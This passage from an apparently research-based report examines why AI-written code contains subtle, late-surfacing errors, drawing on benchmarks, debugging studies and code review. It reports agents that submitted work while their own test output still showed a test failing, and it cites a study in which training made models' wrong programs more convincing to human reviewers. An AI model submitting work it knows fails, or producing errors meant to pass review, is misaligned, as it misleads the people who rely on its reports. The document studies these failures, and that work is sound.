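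This makes filtering the most certain of the four mechanisms but also the hardest to measure, because measuring it requires knowing which errors the checks removed. Nogueira and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of the effect, since feedback removed most of the missing imports but left most of the affected programs wrong. Better instructions may also filter errors. In Gao and colleagues' survey, wrong code from the early models appears to contain fewer trivial mistakes when people wrote the task descriptions for the purpose instead of taking them from the original projects.

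Agents and careful junior developers both run their code before anyone else sees it and fix the errors they find. The errors left in the finished work of both should therefore be subtle, so this filtering can't by itself explain a difference between them.

Filtering can lower the number of subtle errors but not raise it, so filtering alone cannot explain the results of Wen and colleagues' experiment. The share of correct programs barely changed after the training, but the students approved about 48 of every 100 wrong programs, up from 30. Training had replaced errors the students could spot with errors they missed. To find out whether this is happening in current models, researchers would have to count subtle errors on first attempts, before any checks, and see whether they become more common from one model to the next or only make up a larger share of all errors.

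The amount of code also matters. If a team trusts the checks in the example enough to accept three times as many programs from the model, it ends up with 30 wrong programs again, and 24 of them are now subtly wrong.

### Is tidy code still a good sign?

All four mechanisms concern the code, but whether code looks right also depends on what the reader expects. When a person writes clear names, helpful comments and short functions, readers can reasonably take this as some evidence of care and skill, because a programmer who makes the effort to tidy code has probably thought about unusual inputs too.

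How strongly tidiness suggests that code is correct depends on how often wrong code is also tidy. Suppose that half of a junior developer's programs are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones are tidy. A tidy program then has a 67% chance of being correct. Now suppose that half of a model's programs are also correct, but that 98% of the correct ones and 95% of the wrong ones are tidy. A tidy program from the model has only a 51% chance of being correct. These numbers are invented, and the studies of models described here don't compare how often correct and wrong programs are tidy, for either juniors or models.

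The model's numbers may be close together because imitation gives wrong code the same names and layout as correct code. Improta and colleagues found that the models' functions were shorter than the human ones, had about half the branching and followed a more uniform style. A reader could easily assume that whoever wrote such code had found a simple solution. But once the researchers allowed for the size of a function, measures of its complexity carried little information. A function may also be short because it leaves out checks for unusual inputs.

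Messy code could still be a warning sign, even though tidy code is only weak evidence of correctness. The wrong programs that misled the students in Wen and colleagues' study were harder to follow than those the model wrote before the training, so a reviewer who rejected whatever was hard to follow might have approved fewer of them.

Tidy code from a model may also reflect the project more than the model. In Sun and colleagues' study, agents wrote more secure code next to secure applications and less secure code next to insecure ones, and they copied more when told to follow the existing style. A function that closely matches the surrounding code may therefore share its good practices, its bugs or both. A reviewer can learn something about a junior programmer from how neat their code is, but with an agent it may be more useful to find out which existing code it copied and whether that code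 is correct.

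## Why do the errors surface late?

A mistake in finished code can surface late for two reasons. The conditions that trigger it may be rare. The bug in Bloch's binary search, for example, appeared only with a list of about a billion items. Or people may build more code on top of the mistake before anyone checks it. Two benchmarks from late 2026 test coding agents on these two kinds of delay.

### Waiting for the trigger

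How long a fault stays hidden depends on how people use the program as well as on the code. Suppose a fault affects one use in 10,000. Fifty tests on typical inputs have about a 0.5% chance of exposing it. A company whose staff use the program 100 times a day will encounter it after about 100 days on average, while on a website with 100,000 uses a day it will occur about ten times on the first day. If the fault produces wrong results without an error message and staff notice only one in twenty, the company will take more than five years on average to discover it.

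*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a bug that people introduced into Pytest, a tool that finds and runs tests in Python projects. Pytest normally skips virtual environments, folders where a project keeps its own copies of packages, because those packages often contain their own tests. It used to recognise these folders by their activation scripts.

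On 28 June, lazka (2024), in *Support venv detection on Windows with mingw Python*, reported that this check failed for one Windows version of Python, which puts the script in a folder where Pytest looked only on other systems. One of lazka's suggestions was to look for `pyvenv.cfg` instead, a file that should be in every virtual environment. In simplified form:

```python
# before: look for an activation script
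folder = path / ("Scripts" if on_windows else "bin")
return any(f.name in activation_scripts for f in folder.iterdir())

# after: look for the marker file
return (path / "pyvenv.cfg").is_file()
```

Two maintainers agreed that the file was enough. To be safe, lazka looked up the official definition of a virtual environment, which includes the file. zachsnicker (2024), who was new to the project, wrote the change and updated the tests. Lazka and a maintainer reviewed it, and the maintainer merged it the same day.

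The problem didn't surface for three weeks because most users didn't have the new code yet. Pytest 8.3.0 came out on 20 July, according to the release notes in *Update dependency pytest to v8*, and the problem surfaced the next day. Conda, another popular tool for managing Python packages, created environments without `pyvenv.cfg`, so Pytest now treated them as ordinary folders and collected the tests of every package installed there.

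On 23 July, a commenter on zachsnicker's change wrote that it was "basically breaking pytest support in conda environments" and asked the maintainers to undo it. The maintainers instead added a separate check for conda and released it in version 8.3.2 on 24 July. According to the description of the fix, *explicitly detect conda envs* (2024), the old code had recognised conda environments by accident, because it looked for so many files.

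The change was simple, followed the official definition, and came with tests, so nobody was careless. It broke undocumented behavior that had worked only by accident. The corrected release came 26 days after the change, but 22 of those days were spent waiting for version 8.3.0, so the fault was less well hidden than the dates suggest.

Some faults surface only when someone measures a program's speed. A model-written replacement for the database program SQLite passed its tests but took 1,815 milliseconds for a lookup that SQLite does in 0.09, about 20,000 times as long. SQLite keeps the rows of a table in a tree, sorted by a key, so a search for the row with `id = 5` can go almost straight to it. The replacement also had a working tree, but its code for planning searches did not treat `id` as the key, so it read through the table row by row. Both methods return the same row, so a test that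 checks only the row will pass.

### Can agents foresee a later bug?

Patel and colleagues turned cases like the one in Pytest into a benchmark called Foresight-SWE. It contains 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. In each pair, the first change did what its developers wanted but introduced a defect, and the second fixed it.

The researchers started with 11,609 candidate pairs of code changes, most of them found with SZZ, an error-prone method of tracing bug fixes to their causes. They used language models to discard pairs in which the first change did not seem to have caused the bug. They then ran the tests that came with each fix and kept a pair only if those tests failed after the first change and passed after the second. A team member who had not helped build the benchmark checked a tenth of the pairs and agreed in 90.9% of cases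 that the second change fixed a bug from the first. Because SZZ misses fixes that only add lines, the benchmark probably includes too few bugs caused by missing checks.

The median time between the two changes was 88 days, and the longest was more than three years. This includes any wait for a release, as in Pytest, and the time taken to write the fix, which was probably short. In Django's bug tracker, one of the sources for the benchmark, the median time from report to fix was 5.3 days. If the other projects are similar, most of the 88 days had passed before anyone reported the problem.

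In 129 of the 212 pairs, the defect makes the program return a wrong result without raising an error. A language model estimated that 125 of the fixes would take a developer less than 15 minutes, compared with 47 of the original changes.

In the experiment, an agent received the project as it was before the first change, along with a description of what the change should achieve. The description did not mention the defect, and the researchers had discarded descriptions that told the agent to use the developers' faulty approach. They then ran two sets of hidden tests on the agent's code, one for the stated task and one for the later defect.

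On average, the eleven models completed the stated task in 60.7% of cases, but they also avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases. Part of this gap arises because a model that fails the task gets no credit for avoiding the defect. In the tasks they completed, the models avoided the defect about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, in 24.5% of cases. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed the most tasks, 92.0%, but did both in 20.8% of cases. On average, the models did both in 18.5% of cases when the defect raises an error and in 12.5% when it is silent.

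One task that all eleven models failed came from a Python library that builds classes from a list of fields. Users can supply a function of their own, a callback, that changes the list. The library used to check the order of the fields before running the callback, and the task was to check it afterwards. In simplified form, the new code looks like this:

```python
fields = callback(fields)   # the user's function
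check_order(fields)         # reads every field
build_class(fields)         # reads them again
```

If the callback returns a list, this works. But users of the library often wrote callbacks that return a generator, which produces its items one at a time and can be read only once. The check then uses up all the fields, and nothing is left for building the class. The fix is to turn the result into a fixed sequence first:

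```python
fields = tuple(callback(fields))
```

Any Python programmer could write this line after hearing what was wrong. Patel and colleagues gave five models a description of each defect and the project as it was just before the fix, and the models repaired 91.2% of the defects. Given the original task, the same five completed it and avoided the defect in 19.9% of cases. The models can write most of these fixes but often fail to identify the need for one. However, the description also specifies what the code should do, which the original request may have left open.

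### Why the test shows no human advantage

The benchmark includes only defects that a project's own developers introduced and their reviewers missed, so the original developers would score zero on the same scale. The results are therefore not evidence that people are better than language models at foreseeing problems.

Suppose people avoid 95 of 100 possible defects and a model avoids 80 of the same 100. A benchmark built like this one would contain only the five that people missed. Those five are probably hard for anyone to foresee, which makes the model look worse than it is. The benchmark would also leave out any defect that the model introduces and people avoid, which makes the model look better than it is. The model's score on the five is therefore not enough to determine whether people or the model make fewer mistakes overall.

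The benchmark also can't show whether agents catch bugs that are peculiar to their own code, despite the question in the paper's title. For each task, it tests for one defect that people had introduced earlier. An agent that avoids this defect may introduce another that no test covers. A direct comparison of agents and junior developers would also have to follow the code for months, to give defects in both groups' code time to surface.

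### Asking for foresight

If agents can repair a defect once they know about it, they may only need a reminder to look for defects. Patel and colleagues tried two kinds of reminder on three models. For the first, they added a paragraph to the request telling the agent that the description might not cover every edge case, and that it should work out the others by reading how the rest of the project calls the code and what similar code already handles. The paragraph also told the agent not to change unrelated parts of the project. For the second, they waited until the agent had finished, ran the review command built into Claude Code or Codex, and had the agent repair whatever the review found.

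The first figure in each cell below is the share of tasks the agent completed, and the second is the share it completed without the later defect.

| Instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 84.4% / 18.4% | 77.8% / 24.5% | 59.9% / 17.0% |
| With a reminder about edge cases | 82.5% / 31.6% | 75.5% / 32.5% | 44.8% / 13.7% |
| With a review afterwards | 69.8% / 24.1% | 68.4% / 35.8% | 57.1% / 18.4% |
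| With both | 70.3% / 32.5% | 64.6% / 35.8% | 42.5% / 14.2% |

The reminder about edge cases helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed four fewer of the 212 tasks but avoided the defect in 28 more. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse with the same reminder. It completed 32 fewer tasks, and the number it completed without the defect fell by seven.

Review raised the second figure for all three models, though by only three tasks for Sonnet, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that popular review instructions did not help. However, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 31 fewer tasks after reviewing its work than before. Even the best results in the table are far below what the models achieved when the defect had already been identified.

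An agent can avoid a later defect but fail the original task, as an example from aiohttp, a Python library for sending and receiving web requests, shows. The task was to stop cancelled requests from releasing a connection too early. The developers' solution blurred the difference between closing a connection and releasing it for further use, which a later change had to restore. With the plain request, Claude Opus 5 chose the same solution and introduced the same defect. With the reminder, it avoided the defect but made extra cleanup changes that caused the tests for the original task to fail.

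Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which failure a team would notice sooner. If a new feature doesn't work at all, the person who asked for it will probably find out the same day, while a latent defect may go unnoticed for months. But the tests for the stated task also check that older features still work, so some of the lost tasks may have failed because of regressions that are just as easy to miss. Patel and colleagues point out another drawback, which they did not measure. An agent can pass more of these tests by adding checks everywhere, and the benchmark does not penalize unnecessary ones.

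### Twenty requests in a row

The other kind of delay happens when people give an agent one request after another without checking the results. A mistake in the code for the first request may then go unnoticed while the agent writes more code that relies on it. Cuadron and Gupta designed the BOBA benchmark to measure how this affects a project.

The researchers divided the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Language models wrote the requests, based on the tests that the projects' developers had added at each step. An agent worked through each chain in order, continuing each time from the code it had left after the previous request. After each request, the researchers ran hidden tests for that request and all the earlier ones, but never showed the agent the results. Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

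The agents completed about 95% of single requests on the developers' own code, but only 66% to 84% of requests in the chains, depending on the model. Only 51% of the chains ended with code that passed every test, and 39% were flawless, meaning that every request passed straight away and nothing broke later. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 66.7% of chains correct at the end and 55.8% flawless. Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, with 39.2% and 27.5%.

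The drop from 95% to 51% looks dramatic, but simple arithmetic explains much of it. If an agent fails each request with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance that it gets through 20 requests without a single failure is

```text
(1 − p)²⁰
```

While a chain was still flawless, the models failed about 3% to 6% of requests. For the share of chains that stay flawless, the formula gives 0.97²⁰, or 54%, at a 3% failure rate and 0.94²⁰, or 29%, at 6%. The actual shares ranged from 28% to 56%, so the formula fits well. When Cuadron and Gupta applied it with each model's own failure rate, it overestimated the share by at most three percentage points.

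A project can go wrong even if the agent doesn't get worse along the way. An agent that consistently had a 95% chance of handling each request correctly would complete only 36% of 20-request chains without a mistake. The same would be true of a junior developer who made an unnoticed mistake in one request out of twenty. But no people attempted the chains, so the actual rate for juniors is unknown.

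About one in six of the recorded failures seem to have come from faulty tests, so the benchmark probably makes the agents look somewhat less reliable than they are. Small changes in the failure rate make a large difference over 20 requests. If a failure rate of 5% is really 4.2%, the share of 20-request chains with no failures rises from 36% to 42%.

The failures also clustered in certain chains. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 44 of the 280 chains, and none failed on 46. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failure was on the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The formula is useful for a whole set of projects, but the risk in any one project depends a lot on whether it includes a hard request. Switching models for that request may not help much.

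### The newest feature usually works

A person who occasionally checks an agent's work would probably try the feature they had just asked for, which would have been misleading in these chains. After the last request, the agents' code passed that request's own tests in 84% to 94% of chains, depending on the model, but in 29% to 55% of chains it failed at least one test from an earlier request or from the original project.

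Suppose the third request for a shop's website adds discount codes, but the function that checks them wrongly rejects any with a lowercase letter. The fourth request adds gift cards and the fifth adds an order history, and both work. The shop's owner tries each feature when it is finished and is satisfied. Weeks later, a customer complains about a discount code, and by then several other parts of the website use the same function.

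The agents rarely fixed such mistakes later. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. This is unsurprising, since the agents started each request with no memory of the earlier ones, and nobody had told them that anything was wrong.

### Does it matter who wrote the code underneath?

An agent might do worse in a chain because it has to work with its own code instead of the developers', or because some of its own code is wrong. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta had agents attempt a request on two versions of a project, both of which had passed all the tests so far. The developers had implemented the earlier requests in one version, and the agent had implemented them in the other, with as many retries as the researchers allowed. The table compares the results with those from ordinary chains, where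 some earlier requests may have failed without anyone noticing.

| Model | On the developers' code | On its own code, all tests passed | In a chain, one earlier failure | In a chain, three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 61.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 92.8% | 88.2% | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.7% | 95.0% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
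| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 94.0% | 89.4% | 69.1% |
| GPT-6.1 | 93.4% | 94.0% | 86.1% | 70.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 93.7% | 94.1% | 87.0% | 69.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 87.1% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 91.3% | 84.2% | 66.5% |

Who had written the earlier code made little difference as long as it had passed its tests. The agents did worse on their own code by an average of one percentage point, and never by more than four. But they did much worse after three or more unnoticed failures.

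The last two columns are weaker evidence than they seem, because failures tend to be more common in difficult projects. An agent that has already failed three requests may fail a fourth simply because the project is hard. To check this, Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models reattempt requests that came straight after an unnoticed failure, this time starting from the developers' correct code.

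| Model | Failed after an unnoticed failure | Failed the same requests on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

These requests were harder than average for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which failed more than 13% of them even when the existing code was correct. But all three models failed more often when the existing code was wrong. The difference is clear for two of the models, but for Fable 5 it is small enough that it could be due to chance. Repairing the code also seemed to remove the problem. When an agent had corrected its mistake after being told only that verification had failed, it did about as well on the next request as it did when the code had passed from the start.

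A plausible explanation for much of the difference is that new code uses old code. If the function that looks up a customer returns the wrong one, a new function that sends invoices will send them to the wrong customer too, however well the agent writes it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference remained when the next request did not touch the code of the failed one, although there were few such cases and the estimates are rough. An agent may also take existing code as a guide to how the project should work, and so repeat a misunderstanding in code not directly connected to the original mistake.

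Forgetting the earlier requests seems to explain little of why the errors surface late. In a separate comparison, some agents continued the conversation in which they had made the mistake, and others started a new one on the same code. Fable 5 failed the next request about four percentage points more often in a new conversation, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 showed no clear difference. Remembering the earlier work helped little because the agents believed they had done it correctly.

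The finding about authorship seems to conflict with the earlier experiment by Patel, Hou and colleagues, in which agents usually did better when they started from human code, because the two experiments set different standards for the code that agents started from. In the earlier one, the agents' code had to pass only the project's existing tests, while in the BOBA experiment it had to pass hidden tests for every request up to that point. Tests that cover more behaviour leave fewer differences between an agent's code and the developers' code, so fewer remain to cause errors on the next request.

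The result may also depend on the size of the project. The median project in BOBA had only about 400 lines of code at the start of its first chain. In a codebase of several hundred thousand lines, no set of tests covers everything that other parts of the program rely on, so code that passes all its tests is more likely to contain a defect like the one that broke Pytest for conda users.

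## Why are the errors hard to debug?

Debugging usually takes five steps. A programmer reproduces the failure, forms a hypothesis about its cause, narrows down where the cause is, changes the code, and confirms that the failure is gone. An error message helps with the first three. Suppose a program that prints invoices stops like this:

```text
File "invoice.py", line 48, in add_tax
    return price * rates[country]
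KeyError: 'Malta'
```

The error message shows the line and the missing country, Malta. Printing the invoice again reproduces the failure, and printing it after someone adds Malta's tax rate confirms the fix.

Now suppose that Malta is in the table, but a customer with a €10 discount gets a bill that is slightly too high:

```python
price * 1.18 - 10      # the code: 108.00 for a price of 100
(price - 10) * 1.18    # the shop's rule: 106.20
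```

Someone has to work out the correct invoice amount by hand before programmers have a failure to reproduce. The cause is also harder to narrow down. Programmers often do a binary search through the project's recorded changes, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 changes, but each check needs a way to tell whether that version's invoice is right.

Silent failures in human code cause the same trouble, but model-written code can also make it harder to form a hypothesis and to confirm a fix. A programmer with no hypothesis can ask a human author what a line was for, but if a model wrote the line, perhaps nobody ever knew. If the model got the shop's rule wrong, it may also have written a test that checks for €108.00, which will pass until someone corrects the code and then fail.

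### Nobody remembers why

People find faults faster in code they wrote themselves. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and software developers write one short Java method by hand and another with a chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The experimenter then planted faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, with four in each of the participant's two methods and five in a ready-made solution to the third task.

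| | Written by hand | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Memory seems to explain part of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the faults they found in their handwritten method, but for only 34.3% of those they found in the chatbot's method. Five participants thought that their mistakes while writing had taught them where to look.

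The chatbot still saved time overall, since participants took about 25 minutes to write a method by hand and 15 with the chatbot, and lost half a minute when they looked for faults. That loss could be much larger in a real project, where the code is longer and the search may come months later. The planted faults also made the task easier than real debugging, because each method had passed the experimenter's tests before the faults were added. Participants could compare the faulty code with a correct version they remembered, but someone who accepts a model's mistake has never seen a correct version.

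Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task showed significantly worse understanding. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, in which students who built a website with a coding agent could answer far fewer questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

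*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a related trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers. Those who used AI during a learning task scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and those who had delegated to the AI scored lowest. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that participants chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have been weaker to begin with. It also describes a trial in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, mainly for people who had asked it to explain concepts. Both trials measured learning in general, so they are only indirect evidence about debugging.

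A model may not remember why it wrote something either. Cuadron and Gupta traced a case in lkml, a Python library that writes files in a data-modelling language. An early request in one of their chains specified how the library should write a named block, but two older tests in the project still expected a colon:

```text
orders {      what the request specified
orders: {     what the two older tests expected
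```

Claude Fable 5 followed the request. Two requests later, while working on something else in a new conversation, it ran the project's tests and saw these two fail. It checked that they had already failed before its latest change, then concluded that the colon was missing by mistake and added it. All 87 visible tests passed, but Fable 5 had undone its own correct work. Its only debugging mistake was the hypothesis, since it had reproduced the failure and confirmed its fix.

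### Does debugging take longer?

Developers often say that errors in AI-generated code are hard to debug. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers in 2025, according to CIO Dive. VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax* (2025) reports that 66% were frustrated by AI answers that are almost right, and that 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time than expected. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, all but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93.1% had let AI solve a problem and then not understood the solution.

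In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), people gave nearly the same ratings for finding and fixing bugs with and without AI. They also said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less and more often lost track of what the code should do. In the two years of editor logs covered by *Evolving with AI* (2026), the number of debugging sessions stayed level among AI users and fell slightly among non-users. These counts don't show whether debugging became harder, because they don't include the length of sessions and they miss debugging done by pasting an error message into a chatbot.

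*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a controlled study of debugging, found that programmers without AI solved more tasks correctly than those with it and submitted fewer wrong solutions, which surprised the researchers. AI seemed to help somewhat with the easier tasks, but some of its users spent far too long pursuing a useless idea. The study used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. No study appears to have compared the hours people spend debugging model-written and human-written code.

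### Tests that repeat the mistake

A programmer who wants to confirm a fix usually runs the tests, and a model may have written those too. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a Java function should compare two pieces of text, but the faulty version also requires both to be the same type of object. With invented values, the tests look like this:

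```java
CharSequence a = "abc";
CharSequence b = new StringBuilder("abc");

assertFalse(sameText(a, b));   // written from the faulty code
assertTrue(sameText(a, b));    // written from the correct code
```

The model that saw the faulty code worked out what it does and wrote that down as the expected result.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters. Five models, mostly small ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions to short Python tasks. The researchers kept wrong solutions that ran without crashing and failed no more than half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote its own tests. A test counted as detecting the fault if the wrong program failed it and a correct program passed.

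Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step or to question its own tests didn't make up for having seen the code. Even deliberately vague task descriptions were a better basis for tests than the code.

The weaker tests did run the faulty code. Both kinds of test ran more than 95% of the lines on average, and the tests written from the description alone in many cases triggered the wrong behaviour less often than the others. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference lies in the tests' expected results. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) supports this. When models saw buggy code, 3.84% of their tests accepted the bug as correct behaviour and only 2.98% exposed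 it.

Anyone debugging model-written code should therefore write the test from the request, preferably before looking at the code. Even those tests missed three-quarters of the faults in the experiment. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that tests based on the specification detect more faults, but that a person still has to check the expected results.

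### The same mistake five times

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows why it may not help to let a model retry a failed fix, or to run it several times and choose the most common answer. Four models each attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times, starting from a fresh copy of the project each time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
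| Runs that submitted a patch | 97% | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| Runs that fixed the bug | 65% | 44% | 50% | 18% |
| Tasks with five patches, all wrong | 7 | 19 | 4 | 33 |

GPT-5 failed in 56% of its runs, and it failed all five runs on 19 of the 50 tasks. If each run had failed independently with that probability, it would have failed all five on about three tasks (0.56⁵, or 5.5%). On most tasks, a model either succeeded in every run or failed in every run.

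In one of these tasks, the astronomy library Astropy was silently converting a certain kind of table column into another type. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, which took four lines. Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning that the conversion would be removed in future. That is a common way to change behaviour that users may depend on, but the task didn't call for it. Claude did this in all five runs, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way, in about seven steps.

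The wrong patches for a task did resemble one another, but Mehta overstates this by calling them nearly identical. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text of GPT-5's failed patches for the same task overlapped by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.01 for patches to different tasks, which would have little in common because they change different files. A measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.85 for the same task and 0.53 for different tasks. The Astropy case is better evidence of a shared misreading than these averages.

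Taking a majority vote across several runs makes a shared misreading look more certain. If each run has a 20% chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, a majority of five runs will be wrong only about 6% of the time. That rises to 99% if each run has a 90% chance of misreading the task. Whoever counts the votes sees strong agreement in both cases.

Retrying helps when someone can recognise a correct answer. GPT-5 would have fixed 58% of the tasks instead of 44% with the best of three runs, but choosing the best run requires a test that distinguishes the correct patch from the wrong ones. Newer models show the same pattern on Cuadron and Gupta's longer chains, where a model completed a chain in at least one of eight attempts 71% of the time, compared with 51% for a single attempt. However, all ten models failed all eight attempts on 19 of the 280 chains.

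Mehta also tried two changes to the instructions. In one, the agent had to explain how it understood the bug and how it planned to fix it before editing anything. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. In the other, GPT-5 had to write a small failing test first. It took more steps and fixed 44.0%, although the number of tasks with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16. An agent that has misread a bug report will probably base both its explanation and its test on that misreading.

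In a final experiment, Mehta applied the developers' fix before giving the agent the original bug report. A programmer who tried to reproduce the failure would find that it no longer occurred. But on ten tasks with five runs each, the models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. Only GPT-5 often left the code unchanged, in 40% of its runs. The bug report was misleading, though, and a person might also trust it too much.

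Most of these models date from 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. Some of the eight tasks that no model solved may also have had faulty tests. Cuadron and Gupta cite an OpenAI audit, concentrated on frequently failed tasks, that found more than 16% of the benchmark defective. But newer agents still edit correct code. When Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed verification, the agents resubmitted it unchanged only about 1% of the time, though about 98% of the results still passed.

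### What an agent can do with "that's wrong"

A user often knows that something is wrong but not what. Cuadron and Gupta tested how well an agent could repair its errors with so little information. They took requests that an agent had completed wrongly in their chains and told it only that external verification had failed. In a variant, they added the names of the failing hidden tests, but not the tests themselves. They also tried repeating the bare message after each failed repair.

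Some agents received the message in the conversation where they had made the mistake. Others started a new conversation with the same code and the original request, so the table gives the setting for each model. The figures show the share of failed requests that the agents repaired.

| Message | GPT-5.6, same conversation | Kimi K3, same conversation | Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | GPT-6.1, new conversation |
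|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Failed", once | 30.0% | 29.5% | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| "Failed", up to four times | 47.6% | 52.6% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| "Failed", up to eight times | 53.9% | 58.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Failing tests named, once | 46.4% | 46.8% | 44.5% | 37.1% |

In the same conversation, naming the tests once led to about as many repairs as three or four bare rejections. After the fourth rejection, the models repaired at most another 2.3% of the failures with each further one, and more than 40% remained after eight. In a new conversation, even four bare rejections led to far fewer repairs than naming the tests once. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra did best after a single bare rejection, repairing about 45% of their failures in the same conversation.

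The name of a failed test helps an agent narrow down where the error is, which a bare rejection doesn't. With a name such as `test_option_decorator`, the agent can look at the decorators instead of rereading everything it wrote. Part of this benefit may be less useful in practice, because a test's name can also hint at a requirement that the request left out. And a name doesn't help if the agent dismisses it. In at least 43 of 300 failures that Cuadron and Gupta sampled from earlier runs, the agent's own test output had named a test that its submission later failed. The agent's last mention of the test still showed it failing, and the agent submitted the work anyway.

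Repairs can also break working code. When agents received one bare message after each failed request, without the names of the failing tests and in a new conversation each time, the average share of chains that ended with correct code rose from 51% to 59%. But the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked also rose for all ten models, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Naming the failing tests made each repair more likely to break something. Opus 5.5 broke a passing test in 12.0% of repairs with named tests and 7.2% without, possibly because it changed more code when the tests were named.

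### Once someone can describe the fault

Models have been good at spotting small faults in short programs for some time. In *Decoding Logic Errors*, MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues (2023) gave three short C functions, some with a planted bug, to 964 first-year students and to GPT-3 and GPT-4.

| | Students | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the planted bug | 34.5% | 87.3% | 99.2% |
| Recognised correct code as correct | 92.8% | 79.4% | 42.2% |

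GPT-4 missed almost no bugs but flagged more than half of the correct code, often over trivial things such as names. If one function in ten had a bug, about five in six of GPT-4's warnings would be false. Some of the warnings about "correct" code may have been fair, though. One of those functions averages the negative numbers in a list and divides by zero if there are none.

Current models can repair much larger programs if they know what is wrong. They fixed most of the latent defects in Foresight-SWE once they had a description. The older models in Mehta's study also had a task with a clear symptom, a program that could not save a chart with a movable legend. Claude and GPT-5 fixed it in all five runs, with GPT-5 needing only about ten steps each time, but Gemini never got as far as editing the code.

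All five repairs succeeded, a far better rate than agents achieved when given only a rejection or the name of a test. A single task is weak evidence, and the models and benchmarks differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty lies in noticing the error and saying what the code should have done. In the invoice example, little work remains once someone points out that the discount comes off before tax.

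Some developers already leave bug fixing to the model. One commenter on Cal Newport's blog post *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* (2026) has built several products with Claude Code and lets it fix the bugs that appear in use. The commenter considers these bugs no different from those in human code. Another commenter, an engineer, used Claude Fable to fix a nasty bug in an unfamiliar part of a project, and the model produced a fix immediately. The engineer spent several days reviewing it, asked for a few adjustments, and got it through a strict code review. A week later, the engineer could barely explain the fix to a manager and decided to go back to writing code by hand.

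## What does code review catch?

Unlike the engineer in that last example, developers who submitted code for review had traditionally written it themselves and could answer questions about it.

### What review was for

Formal code inspection began with a 1976 paper by Fagan at IBM. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes it as a six-stage process, from planning to follow-up, that took up to 3% of a project's total effort. Most teams now use a lighter process in which a developer submits a change, a few colleagues read the changed lines (the diff) when they have time, and the developer answers their comments or revises the code. Small changes suit this process best. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) cites large studies in which a lower proportion of the comments on bigger changes were useful.

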